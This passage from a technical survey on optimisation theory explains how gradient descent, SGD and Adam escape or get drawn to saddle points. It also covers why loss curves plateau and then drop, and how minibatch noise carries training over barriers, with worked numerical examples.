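| Gradient descent | a gradient of at most ε, possibly at a saddle | ℓΔ/ε² |
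| Gradient descent from a random start, in Lee and colleagues | no convergence to a strict saddle | no limit given |
| SGD with added noise, in *Escaping From Saddle Points* | a point near a local minimum, if all saddles are robustly strict | polynomial in d, with a power of at least 4 |
| Perturbed gradient descent, in Jin and colleagues | small gradient and no strongly negative curvature, with high probability | ℓΔ/ε² times a factor of order log⁴ d |

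Going from a million parameters to a billion multiplies d⁴ by 10¹² but log⁴ d by only about 5. The calculation for one saddle shows why. A random push of length r in d dimensions has a component of about r/√d in any particular direction. A push of length 0.001 in a million dimensions moves the parameters about 10⁻⁶ in the downhill direction, the starting distance in the example above. With a hundred times as many parameters, this distance is ten times smaller and escape takes about 2,300 more steps.

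The proof has to work for a loss that is not exactly quadratic. Jin and colleagues showed that the points in the ball from which gradient descent fails to escape form a thin, pancake-shaped region that may be curved. If two points in the ball differ only along the most negative curvature direction, by more than a small fraction of r/√d, at least one of them escapes. The region is therefore so thin that a random point is unlikely to fall in it.

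A later method escapes faster by using gradients to find a downhill direction and then taking one larger step along it. According to *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021), this lowers the loss by a constant amount after about log d steps, for a fixed ε. Perturbed gradient descent is guaranteed a decrease of only about 1/log³ d.

### Saddles without negative curvature

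All these results rely on negative curvature, which a degenerate saddle lacks. The gradient at such a saddle is also zero, so perturbed gradient descent can stop there and still meet its convergence criterion.

Random starts do not always help either. The loss −x³/3 has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0. From x = −0.1, gradient descent with small steps moves slowly towards zero and never crosses it. The same happens from every nearby point on the left, so a random start has a positive probability of ending at the saddle. By contrast, a random start almost never ends at the origin under gradient flow on the three-weight loss ½(xyz − 1)². There x², y² and z² all change at the same rate, so only starts with |x| = |y| = |z| can reach the origin.

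Escape is also much slower. To the right of zero on the loss −x³/3, each step changes x to x + ηx². The relative growth per step, ηx, shrinks toward zero near the saddle instead of staying at a constant ηγ. Starting from 10⁻⁶ with η = 0.1, the run needs about 10 million steps to reach 1. With −x⁴/4 it needs about 5 trillion. The escape time now grows as a power of the inverse starting distance rather than logarithmically. This matters in practice because deep networks with small starting weights begin near a degenerate saddle at zero, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) note in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*.

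Higher derivatives can reveal some of these ways down. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, call a point a p-th order local minimum if the loss nearby is lower than at the point by at most a constant times the distance from it raised to the power p + 1. The origin of the "monkey saddle" y³ − 3x²y is a second-order local minimum but not a third-order one. Their algorithm always converges to third-order minima. It alternates steps based on the Hessian with steps based on third derivatives, in directions where the third derivatives outweigh the curvature. The third derivatives of a network with a million parameters form a table of 10¹⁸ numbers, so the method is impractical at that size.

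Finding a fourth-order minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Anandkumar and Ge show this by starting from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a polynomial made only of degree-four terms is ever negative. They add a sixth-power term that makes the function grow at large distances. If the polynomial is never negative, the origin is the only fourth-order minimum of the new function. Otherwise, every fourth-order minimum has a negative value. Finding any fourth-order minimum would therefore reveal whether the polynomial is ever negative.

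This result concerns the worst case, and a way down can be easy to find at a particular saddle. At the origin, the first downhill term of the loss ½(wxyz − 1)² is fourth order, yet moving all four weights to 0.1 lowers the loss. The result does rule out an efficient method that works for all smooth losses, so any guarantee for networks with deeply degenerate saddles, such as those for parity, must use the structure of the network.

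### When minibatch noise attracts a run to a saddle

The guarantees above assume noise that pushes in every direction, even at the saddle itself. Lee and colleagues pointed out that minibatch noise often doesn't do this. In the two-weight network, the loss on one example is ½(abx − y)², and its derivatives with respect to a and b are (abx − y)bx and (abx − y)ax. At a = b = 0 both are zero for every example, so every minibatch has a gradient of exactly zero.

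*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-parameter example of such convergence. The loss on each data point is hw²/2, where, in one version, h is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −½, so w = 0 is a local maximum, and full gradient descent moves away from it at any learning rate. With η = 1, each SGD step multiplies w by 1 − h, which is 0 or 3. A single draw of h = 1 sets w to zero, where it stays. After 20 steps, fewer than one run in a million has a nonzero w.

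The average of w over all runs nevertheless grows by 1.5 per step, because the rare survivors are enormous. An analysis of the average would therefore predict a fast escape. The typical run depends on the average of the logarithm of the growth factor, and SGD converges to the critical point when

E[ln|1 − ηh|] < 0.

In this example the two factors are 1 − η and 1 + 2η. When η is below 0.5, their product exceeds 1 and SGD escapes. Between 0.5 and about 1.28, SGD converges to the maximum. Above 1.28 it escapes, but only because the steps are so large that it would leave a minimum too.

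Tuning the learning rate does not always solve the problem. If h is 1 or −1.1 with equal probability, the average curvature is −0.05. Even with the best learning rate up to 1, SGD takes about 610 steps to double its distance from the maximum, whereas full gradient descent with η = 1 takes about 14. Ziyin and colleagues proved that escape can be arbitrarily slow even at the best learning rate.

The guarantee in *Escaping From Saddle Points* does not apply here, because the noise fades near the critical point and grows without limit far from it. Ziyin and colleagues presented their examples as a worst-case analysis and noted that the examples do not conflict with older proofs that SGD avoids saddles when the learning rate decreases to zero.

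*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects this to neural networks and divides saddles into two types by their gradient noise. At a type-I saddle, individual examples have nonzero gradients that average to zero, so each minibatch pushes the run away. At a type-II saddle, every example has a zero gradient in the directions of zero or negative curvature. Each step then multiplies the distance from the saddle by a random factor, as in the one-parameter example. In a small ReLU network, SGD began to leave type-I saddles at once but took much longer to start leaving type-II saddles.

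Type-II saddles are common because the symmetries of networks create them, such as the freedom to swap two hidden units. The point where all weights are zero is also a type-II saddle unless it is a local minimum, so networks with small starting weights begin near one. To first approximation the saddle attracts SGD when

η > 2 · |E[h]| / E[h²],

where E[h] is the average curvature, here negative, and E[h²] measures the strength of the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise and make attraction less likely.

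Ziyin and colleagues studied a network with two weights, u and w, that outputs uwx. They found four kinds of behaviour near the saddle at zero, which they call phases. Near zero, the loss on an example is −xy·uw plus a constant, so one SGD step with learning rate η multiplies u + w by 1 + ηxy and u − w by 1 − ηxy. Suppose xy is 1 or −0.5 with equal probability. The average is positive, so the network should learn weights of the same sign, with u + w growing and u − w shrinking. The logarithm condition gives the following ranges of η.

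| Learning rate | u + w | u − w | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | grows | shrinks | I: correct learning |
| 1 to 1.56 | shrinks | shrinks | III: SGD converges to the saddle |
| 1.56 to 2.56 | shrinks | grows | II: the weights take opposite signs and the output is wrong |
| above 2.56 | grows | grows | IV: complete instability |

Ziyin and colleagues also split phase I in two, according to whether the mean square of u − w shrinks or u − w shrinks only in typical runs. With these data the split is at a learning rate of 0.8.

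The same effect appeared in a network with a single hidden unit, whose loss has a sharp minimum, a flatter minimum and a saddle at zero. As the learning rate rose in the experiment, SGD moved from the sharp minimum to the saddle, and at still higher rates it diverged. The analysis based on logarithms correctly predicted both changes, whereas a stability analysis based on mean squares predicted that SGD would move to the flatter minimum.

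Ziyin and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with 11 million parameters, using batches of 32 and randomly corrupting some labels. Noisy labels and large learning rates pushed weights towards zero, as the theory predicts. With strong label noise, the best accuracy on new images occurred close to the settings at which the weights collapsed to zero. Attraction to a saddle can therefore limit overfitting as well as stop learning, and SGD's noise does not guarantee that a run ends at a minimum.

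### Adaptive optimisers near saddles

Many large networks are trained with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. The best known, Adam, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the step is roughly η even where the gradient is tiny. Suppose the downhill direction at a strict saddle lies along one parameter and there is no noise. Starting at a distance of 10⁻⁶, Adam with η = 0.001 reaches distance 1 within about 1,000 steps. Gradient descent took 13,800 steps in the example at the start of this section, with a much larger η.

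Noise can remove this advantage. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) analyses AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, when noise swamps the gradient for most parameters. Adam's denominator then reflects the noise and no longer magnifies the weak downhill signal. The learning rate must also be small enough that random movement in the other directions doesn't carry the run out of the region. Together, these effects make the escape time at least order √D for a weight matrix with D entries. The paper contrasts AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that makes updates equally large in all directions of each matrix. It describes AdamW as "fundamentally trapped", which overstates the bound, since √D is only 1,000 for a matrix with a million entries.

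Evidence from trained networks is more limited. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify a large image dataset was fine-tuned for 15 epochs on each of two smaller ones. With tuned learning rates, Adam outperformed SGD on both, although SGD usually does better on images, and Adam's final Hessian had less negative curvature. This is consistent with Adam escaping saddles faster. But negative curvature alone doesn't show that a run is near a saddle, because the gradient must also be small, and Adam could have done better for other reasons.

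An optimiser can rescale the gradient without being able to escape a saddle point. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) compares optimisers on a network fitted to one image, with no minibatch noise. L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to approximate the curvature, never left the initial saddle. Adam made good early progress but then stalled near a saddle too. SOAP, which rescales the gradient along directions that it estimates from past gradients, came close to Adam's best result but did not exceed it. The paper's explanation is that rescaling evens out steep and shallow directions but does not deal with negative curvature. The ranking may not carry over to other tasks, because the comparison used only one image and one network.

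Optimizers with adaptive steps can also be attracted to saddles. The 2021 paper by Ziyin and colleagues includes a case in which AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converges to a local maximum. In the 2024 experiments, Ziyin and colleagues found similar phase diagrams for Adam and SGD.

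## Why does the loss stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly?

A network with small initial weights starts near the saddle point where all weights are zero. Each weight there grows at a rate set by the other weights it multiplies, so the loss barely changes while all of them are tiny. Once the weights are large enough, they speed up one another's growth, and the loss drops in a small fraction of the time it spent flat. Some runs repeat this several times, which gives a loss curve shaped like a staircase. This explanation is exact for certain simplified networks, and plausible but much less certain for transformers.

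### A chain of small weights

Take a network with L layers and one weight per layer, so that its output is the input times the product of the weights. (In this section L counts layers.) Every weight equals a, the product is u = a^L, and the task is to multiply the input by s. The loss is then ½(s − u)². Its slope in any one weight is −(s − u) times the product of the other L − 1 weights, so under gradient flow

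da/dt = a^(L−1)·(s − u).

All the weights have the same slope, so they stay equal. By the chain rule du/dt = L·a^(L−1)·da/dt, and substituting a = u^(1/L) gives an equation from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*:

du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − u).

If s = 1 and every weight starts at 0.01, u is negligible next to s for most of the plateau, so da/dt ≈ a^(L−1).

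| Layers | Early growth rate of each weight | Time until u = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | a | 4.6 |
| 3 | a² | 99 |
| 4 | a³ | about 5,000 |

With two layers, each weight grows exponentially, so growing about a hundredfold takes about ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time. With three layers, da/dt = a², so 1/a falls by 1 per unit of time and takes about 99 units to fall from 100 to about 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps of gradient descent, so the waits are about 460 and 9,900 steps. The two-layer chain is leaving a strict saddle, while the longer chains are leaving degenerate ones.

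The three-layer chain's loss also drops more abruptly. It stays within 1% of its starting value for the first 94 units of time, and by time 101 the product of the weights has reached 99% of its target. The weights grow throughout this flat period. At time 50, halfway through the escape, each has doubled to 0.02, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.002%.

Depth lengthens the wait only when the product of the weights is small. If the three weights start at 0.5, the wait is about 1 unit. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of units on handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased when every network started with the same overall strength, 0.001, but kept growing when the starting weights were ordinary random numbers. A product of many random matrices amplifies a few directions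 and shrinks nearly all the others towards zero, where learning is then slow. Starting with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, removed the delay.

### One mode at a time

A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues split the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs into singular modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. In data on living things, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

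Under the conditions below, each mode behaves like its own two-weight chain with its own target s. If u₀ is the starting strength, the network has learned half of the mode at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

The network learns strong modes first, because the time to learn a mode of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose three modes have strengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and all start at 0.0001. The network half-learns them at times 1.7, 4.6 and 8.5, and the loss steps down from 5.125 to 0.625, then to 0.125, then to zero.

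Each plateau in the loss lies near a saddle point where the network has fully learned the stronger modes and none of the others. From there, the loss falls in the direction of the next mode, where the curvature is −s. How flat the plateaus look depends on the starting weights. A mode takes 2.2/s units of time to grow from 10% to 90% of its strength regardless of where it started, but starting at 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴ roughly doubles the wait before each drop. With larger starting weights, the drops overlap.

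The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that give each mode its own direction among the hidden units. With ordinary random initial weights, the modes compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues simulated that case with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features, and the curves stayed close to the formula but were somewhat delayed. A network with tanh units (an S-shaped activation function) followed similar curves, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

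### The number of layers that start small

If a chain has L weights but only r of them start small, the large ones only rescale the slope. Rawal and DeWeese derive this for a single chain and prove a version for deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. Suppose the r small weights all start at ε. Let κ be the product of the other weights, and let Γ measure the correlation between input and target. Early on, each small weight w follows dw/dt = κΓ·w^(r−1). The table gives the time w takes to grow from ε to 0.1, in units of 1/(κΓ).

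| Layers that start small | Formula | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 − ε | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | ln(0.1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε − 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | (1/ε² − 100)/2 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The theorem has the same three regimes. For fixed Γ, the escape time is constant for r = 1, proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Total depth, width and activation function affect only the constant factor. As ε shrinks, the escape time therefore stays constant for a 50-layer network with one small layer but grows as 1/ε for a three-layer network with three small layers.

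Nonlinear units make the proof harder because the layers might not grow together. In a linear or ReLU network, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared weight norms of neighbouring layers, so layers that start with equal norms keep them equal. For other activation functions σ, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which has magnitude below one millionth when z is 0.01. The drift therefore stays negligible until the escape, and the whole network reduces to one growing signal.

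The result depends on many conditions. The network must be fully connected, have a single output and be trained by gradient flow on squared error. The activation function must be smooth, pass through the origin and have a positive slope there, as tanh does but ReLU does not. The small layers must be the first r, and the remaining layers must not shrink or magnify signals much in any direction. The initial output must overlap slightly with the target, with the right sign.

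The law requires Γ, the length of the average of the target times the input vector, to be above zero. This is the condition most likely to fail. For example, if the input x is normally distributed and the target is x² − 1, the target times the input is x³ − x, which averages to zero. The law then makes no prediction, and any escape has to rely on weaker, higher-order correlations. (Leap complexity, discussed under the order of the training data, deals with such targets.) Even a target made of several strong features can have a small Γ, because their contributions add as vectors and can cancel.

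Rawal and DeWeese tested the scaling for r from 1 to 6. For each r they fitted the unknown constant to one run at the smallest ε, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the measured times over 12 random starts. They also used inputs from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. A constant fitted on one MNIST condition also worked for CIFAR-10, other target directions and other starting scales. Targets built from the class labels followed the same law but needed a separate constant, again fitted on one MNIST condition. Full-batch gradient descent and minibatch SGD gave matching times, although the theorem covers neither. In a separate comparison, Γ predicted held-out escape times to within about 0.8%, while the plain sum of the features' strengths, which ignores cancellation, was off by about 49%.

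The analysis above covers only the first escape from the saddle. With a single output, the features that correlate with the inputs leave the saddle together, in fixed proportions, because the correlation between input and target is a single vector. The staircase in Saxe and colleagues' networks needs several outputs, and hence several modes. How a nonlinear single-output network behaves after its first drop is an open question.

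### Small networks inside large ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes a way for training to move from one plateau to the next that doesn't depend on linear units. It builds on the fact that splitting a neuron turns a critical point of a narrow network into a critical point of a wider one. Adding a unit with zero weights does the same, as does adding a rescaled copy of an existing unit in a ReLU network, or any linear combination of existing units in a linear network. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the saddles along the way had zero, proportional or linearly dependent units, and none came from simply splitting a unit.

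The best solution of a one-unit network usually cannot fit the data, so in a wider network it is either a saddle or a poor local minimum. In deep linear networks it is always a saddle, and in other networks it is a saddle under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues prove that solutions of narrower networks are nested in wider ones for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, and for networks of any depth.

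Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. They are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it reaches them. For example, two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical. In networks where a unit with zero weights has zero output, its weights stay at zero. A wide network on such a manifold can compute only what a narrower network could. At a saddle with h effective units, a small perturbation that makes one more unit effective moves the weights onto the manifold for h + 1 units, and gradient flow along it typically ends at the next saddle. In simulations of six small architectures, including ReLU, convolutional and simplified attention networks, the network at the middle plateau computed a function that one unit could express, and the final solution used two units.

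A real training run starts near a manifold but never exactly on it, so some mechanism must keep it close. Zhang and colleagues find two, and both require some weights to grow much faster than others.

In linear networks, the data cause the units to align and act as a single unit. Suppose the data have two modes with strengths 1 and 0.5, so that the weights along them grow as e^t and e^(t/2), and both weights start at 0.0001. When the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.01. The same happens in every unit, so they all align with the strongest mode.

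In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, small differences in the random initialization let one unit grow well before the others. Near zero, a unit's size v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², as in the three-weight chain. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the second is still below 0.04 when the first reaches 1. The first drop in loss therefore comes almost entirely from one unit, while the others stay near zero.

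The two mechanisms predict different effects. Adding units should hardly affect the plateaus of a linear network, but it should shorten those of simplified (linear) attention by narrowing the gaps between the leading random starts. Making all the modes equally strong should remove every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shorten the plateaus in attention. Simulations matched these predictions. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights with a low-rank structure, close to a manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell immediately before reaching plateaus, so small starting weights are not strictly necessary for plateaus to occur.

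A network initialized with large, unstructured random weights starts far from these manifolds, and the staircase disappears. Plateaus shorten gradually as the initial scale increases, though at intermediate scales the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. Tanh networks are another exception. Their units first align as linear units do, but aligned tanh units of different sizes are not equivalent to a single unit, so nothing keeps training near the narrower network. The analysis of the training dynamics is partly heuristic and covers two-layer networks. Its extension to deep networks is a conjecture that simulations support.

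### Predicting when each drop comes

Nested saddles explain which functions a training run passes through, but little about how long it stays at each. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) estimates these times for two-layer networks with tiny starting weights. It divides the hidden units into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to affect it much.

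During a plateau the active units have settled, and the remaining error is effectively fixed. Each dormant unit turns independently towards the direction in which its output best matches that error. Kunin and colleagues call the degree of match the unit's utility. The dormant units also grow, and the first to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. The active units then jointly lower the loss until they settle again, which leaves a new error for the remaining dormant units to match. An active unit can also shrink and become dormant again.

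A unit's wait ends when its utility, added up over time, reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the unit's starting size and on κ, the number of weight factors in the unit's output near zero. For a starting size of 0.01, the threshold is −ln 0.01 = 4.6 if κ = 2 and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 if κ = 3. These are the waiting times of the two- and three-weight chains.

For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, Kunin and colleagues proved that this scheme matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture a formula for the sequence of drops that fits their simulations and extends Saxe and colleagues' result to correlated inputs. In an attention-only linear transformer, the scheme reproduces an earlier result that attention heads learn the main directions of variation in the data one at a time.

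Their most detailed nonlinear case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network adds two numbers modulo p, and each number is encoded as a fixed pattern of p values, rotated by that many places. The theory predicts that the network learns the pattern's component frequencies in order of size, largest first. In one experiment, p was 20 and the pattern had three frequencies, with Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. By their formula, the loss should step from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero, and the network learned the frequencies in the predicted order. The lower bound on the wait before each drop grows with the inverse cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times longer if the dormant units are equally small. The analysis of the drops makes the simplifying assumption that a whole group of units with the same frequency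 activates at once.

No one has yet proved that the scheme matches gradient flow in general, and it could fail for tanh networks, for example. Tanh units meet its basic requirement of zero output for zero input, but Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks usually don't move from saddle to saddle.

### What happens during a transformer's plateau

A transformer's attention layers determine how much each position in a sequence of tokens draws on each earlier one. The table of these amounts is called the attention map. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks whose best attention map they could work out in advance.

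Their main task is a moving sum. The model reads 16 numbers and has to output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input begins 3, 9, 12, the correct output begins 3, 12, 4. The model has one layer and one attention head, and uses a simplified, linear form of attention. Each training step uses 256 fresh examples. The loss falls at first, barely changes between about step 50 and step 150, and then drops to its lowest value.

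The model keeps changing during the plateau. It already gets the first output right, which only requires copying. For the others, it tends to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of its outputs equal the next one. Its internal representations of the output positions after the first become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither pattern exists before training. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct positions climbs gradually from near 0 towards its final value of about 0.8, and much of that rise comes before the loss drops. Similarly, the weights in the three-weight chain move steadily while the loss barely changes.

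Other tasks gave similar loss curves, often with a partial solution specific to the task. On multi-digit addition, the model learned the final carry first. When it had to rearrange a sequence in a given order, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. The plateaus were very short when the model copied or reversed a sequence, and the loss had no plateau when it repeated one number. The plateau also appeared with several layers or heads, with standard softmax attention (where it lasted longer), and with SGD instead of Adam.

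Gopalani and Hu then altered training on the moving sum to see whether attention was the cause.

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention on the correct positions multiplied by 10 from the start | faster learning, similarity peaks at about 0.6 and only briefly |
| The same attention multiplied by 0.5 or 0.2 | much later drop, longer collapse and repetition |
| Embeddings and the weights that set the attention map fixed at their final values | no significant plateau, similarity up to about 0.45 |
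| Embeddings and all attention weights fixed at their final values | no significant plateau, slightly faster still, similarity about 0.15 |
| Only the other layers, or only the embeddings and output layer, fixed at their final values | plateau, collapse and repetition remain |

These interventions are stronger evidence than the curves, because they lengthen or remove the plateau by changing one part of the network. They show that slow learning of the attention map is the main bottleneck on this task, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why it is slow. One possible explanation is a product of factors that all have to grow together. Supplying the attention part ready-made would then shorten the plateau, much as having fewer small layers does in the escape law. But existing saddle-to-saddle theories for transformers assume conditions such as diagonal attention and vanishing starting weights, which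 these experiments don't impose.

Gopalani and Hu also looked for the same signs in saved early versions of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models from 2023 and 2024. Each model generated eight tokens in reply to 100 simple science questions. In four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations started at 0.4 to 0.65 and exceeded 0.9 within a few training steps. Many replies were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. The collapse therefore also occurs outside toy tasks, but it is brief in these models, and the evidence concerns outputs and representations, not the shape of the loss curve.

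### Is a plateau in a large model a saddle?

A flat loss curve doesn't prove that training is near a saddle point, since the loss also stays nearly constant in a flat region or at a minimum. Gopalani and Hu did not measure curvature, so their plateaus could be saddles or regions of gentle slope.

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) analyse a network with only two tanh units and four weights. Its plateau lies near weights at which a single unit could replace both. They report more positive eigenvalues on the plateau than near the best solution. If these are eigenvalues of the training dynamics, as is usual, each positive one marks a direction in which training moves away, so the plateau has more directions of escape. They also warn that leaving a plateau can lead to overfitting. With noisy data, the weights that reproduce the true function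 are almost never a critical point of the training loss, so training can linger near them and then move on to fit the noise.

For a large model, the first thing to measure is the gradient over a very large batch, because minibatch noise can hide a small gradient. The plateau can be a saddle only if this gradient is close to zero. The second thing to measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is practical to compute even for big networks because it doesn't require the whole matrix. A single measurement isn't enough, because near a degenerate saddle the negative curvature is weak at first and strengthens as training moves away. In the three-weight chain, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.02 when the weights are 0.01 and about −0.2 when they are 0.1. In the two-weight chain, it is close to −1 from the beginning. Either pattern, together with a tiny gradient, would be good evidence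 of a saddle. A small push along the direction of most negative curvature should then end the plateau early.

Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests a more specific test, which is to remove or merge any units that are near zero, proportional to one another or linearly dependent, then see whether the loss stays the same. If it does, the model is behaving like a narrower network. They note that this would be a reliable sign of the saddles they describe only if no other kinds of critical point exist, which they haven't proved.

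Changing the scale ε of the initial weights can test whether a plateau is an escape from a saddle near zero, without computing Hessians. If so, restarting with smaller weights should lengthen the plateau by an amount that grows with the logarithm or a power of 1/ε. There is no reason to expect this response from a plateau far from zero. For a model that takes weeks to train, the test is practical only on scaled-down copies, where the plateau may have a different cause.

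Gopalani and Hu mention another approach, which is to track the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, through the stages of a transformer's training. Flat valleys of good solutions are also degenerate, so identifying a saddle this way would also require measuring negative curvature.

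## Can the randomness of minibatch training carry a network over a barrier?

A run can leave a saddle point by going downhill, but it has to climb to leave a basin, and minibatch noise can push it uphill. The average time to escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise, so noise carries a run over low barriers in a reasonable time and almost never over high ones. The basic formula comes from physics and has to be modified for SGD, because minibatch noise does not behave like thermal noise. Researchers have tested the modified formulas mostly on test functions and very small networks.

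### Kramers' formula

Imagine a particle that slides down the loss L while heat jostles it equally in all directions:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

Here dW is a random kick from Brownian motion, and T is the temperature, in the same units as the loss. At T = 0 this is gradient flow. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews what mathematicians know about the time such a particle takes to get from one minimum to another. With one parameter, the mean time is

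t ≈ 2π / √(h_min · |h_saddle|) × e^(ΔL/T).

ΔL is the energy barrier, h_min is the curvature at the starting minimum, and h_saddle is the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. The formula is named after Hendrik Kramers, who published on it in 1940.

The exponential arises because the particle makes many attempts to escape. In any stretch of time, it has a small chance, roughly e^(−ΔL/T), of receiving enough uphill kicks in a row to get out. Otherwise, it slides back to the bottom and starts again. The escape time therefore varies a lot between runs. About 10% of runs escape within a tenth of the mean time, and 5% are still trapped after three times the mean.

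In the two-basin function from the first section, the barrier out of the poor basin is 0.158, and the curvature along x is 1.68 at the minimum and −0.97 at the top of the barrier. The y direction has no effect because it does not interact with x. The factor in front of the exponential is 4.9 for the poor basin and 4.2 for the good one, whose barrier is 0.357.

| Temperature | Mean time to leave the poor basin | Mean time to leave the good basin |
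|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 250 | 32,000 |
| 0.02 | 13,000 | 240 million |
| 0.01 | 34.6 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is 10 steps, so escape from the poor basin takes about 130,000 steps at temperature 0.02 and about 346 million at 0.01. Once the particle reaches the good basin, it stays there far longer than it stayed in the poor one. Lowering the temperature increases this difference but also makes the particle take longer to reach the good basin.

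With more parameters, the escape time also depends on the shape of the saddle. Each direction other than the one across the barrier multiplies the time by the square root of the ratio of its curvature at the saddle to its curvature at the minimum. If 20 directions are half as curved at the saddle as at the minimum, escape is about 1,000 times faster than if the curvatures were equal. A network has far more than 20 directions, so the width of the saddle could matter as much as its height.

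Mathematicians did not fully prove the formula until 2004. It requires a temperature that is low compared with the barrier, a force that is the gradient of some function, and a minimum and saddle with no zero curvatures. If the saddle is flat in some direction, the factor in front of the exponential depends on the temperature. For flat minima and saddles, Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2022) prove an upper bound on the mean crossing time in *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula*. If the force is not a gradient, the mean crossing time still grows exponentially as the temperature falls, but Berglund shows that the factor in front may not converge.

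### From minibatches to a temperature

SGD fits this picture if minibatch noise acts like heat. Suppose the gradient of a single example varies around the average with variance v in every direction. A batch of B examples reduces this to v/B, and a step with learning rate η adds a random displacement with variance η²v/B. The step covers η units of time, in which heat would add a displacement with variance 2Tη. Setting the two equal gives

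T = ηv / (2B).

This is the effective temperature, proportional to η/B. With v = 12.8, η = 0.1 and B = 32, it is 0.02. Doubling the batch size halves it, which would raise the mean escape time from the poor basin from 130,000 steps to 346 million. Halving the learning rate instead also halves the temperature, but escape then takes about 690 million steps on average because each step covers half as much time.

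Huang and Deng list several limits of this rule. It leaves out momentum, which multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), or tenfold for the common setting m = 0.9. It breaks down for large batches, where the finite size of the steps matters more than the noise. For some architectures, the dependence on η/B may not be linear. The calculation also assumes that v is the same in every direction and at every point in the landscape. Minibatch noise violates both assumptions, which changes the escape law.

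### Noise is stronger in steep directions

Near a minimum, the gradients of individual examples average to about zero, but are not themselves zero. They tend to be large in the directions where the loss curves sharply, since gradient size and curvature both depend on how strongly the network's output responds to a change in the weights. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) approximates the covariance of the minibatch noise as the Hessian divided by the batch size B. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the entries of the two matrices had a correlation of up to 0.999.

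A sharp minimum is then hotter than a flat one. Under this approximation the mean escape time becomes

t ≈ (2π/|h_saddle|) × exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/h_min + (1 − s)/|h_saddle| ) ],

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature of the minimum now sits inside the exponential. Take two minima with curvatures 1 and 4, the same barrier of 0.1 and the same saddle curvature of −1, with B/η = 100 and s = ½. Heat would free the particle from the sharper minimum twice as fast, but SGD leaves it about 1,800 times as fast.

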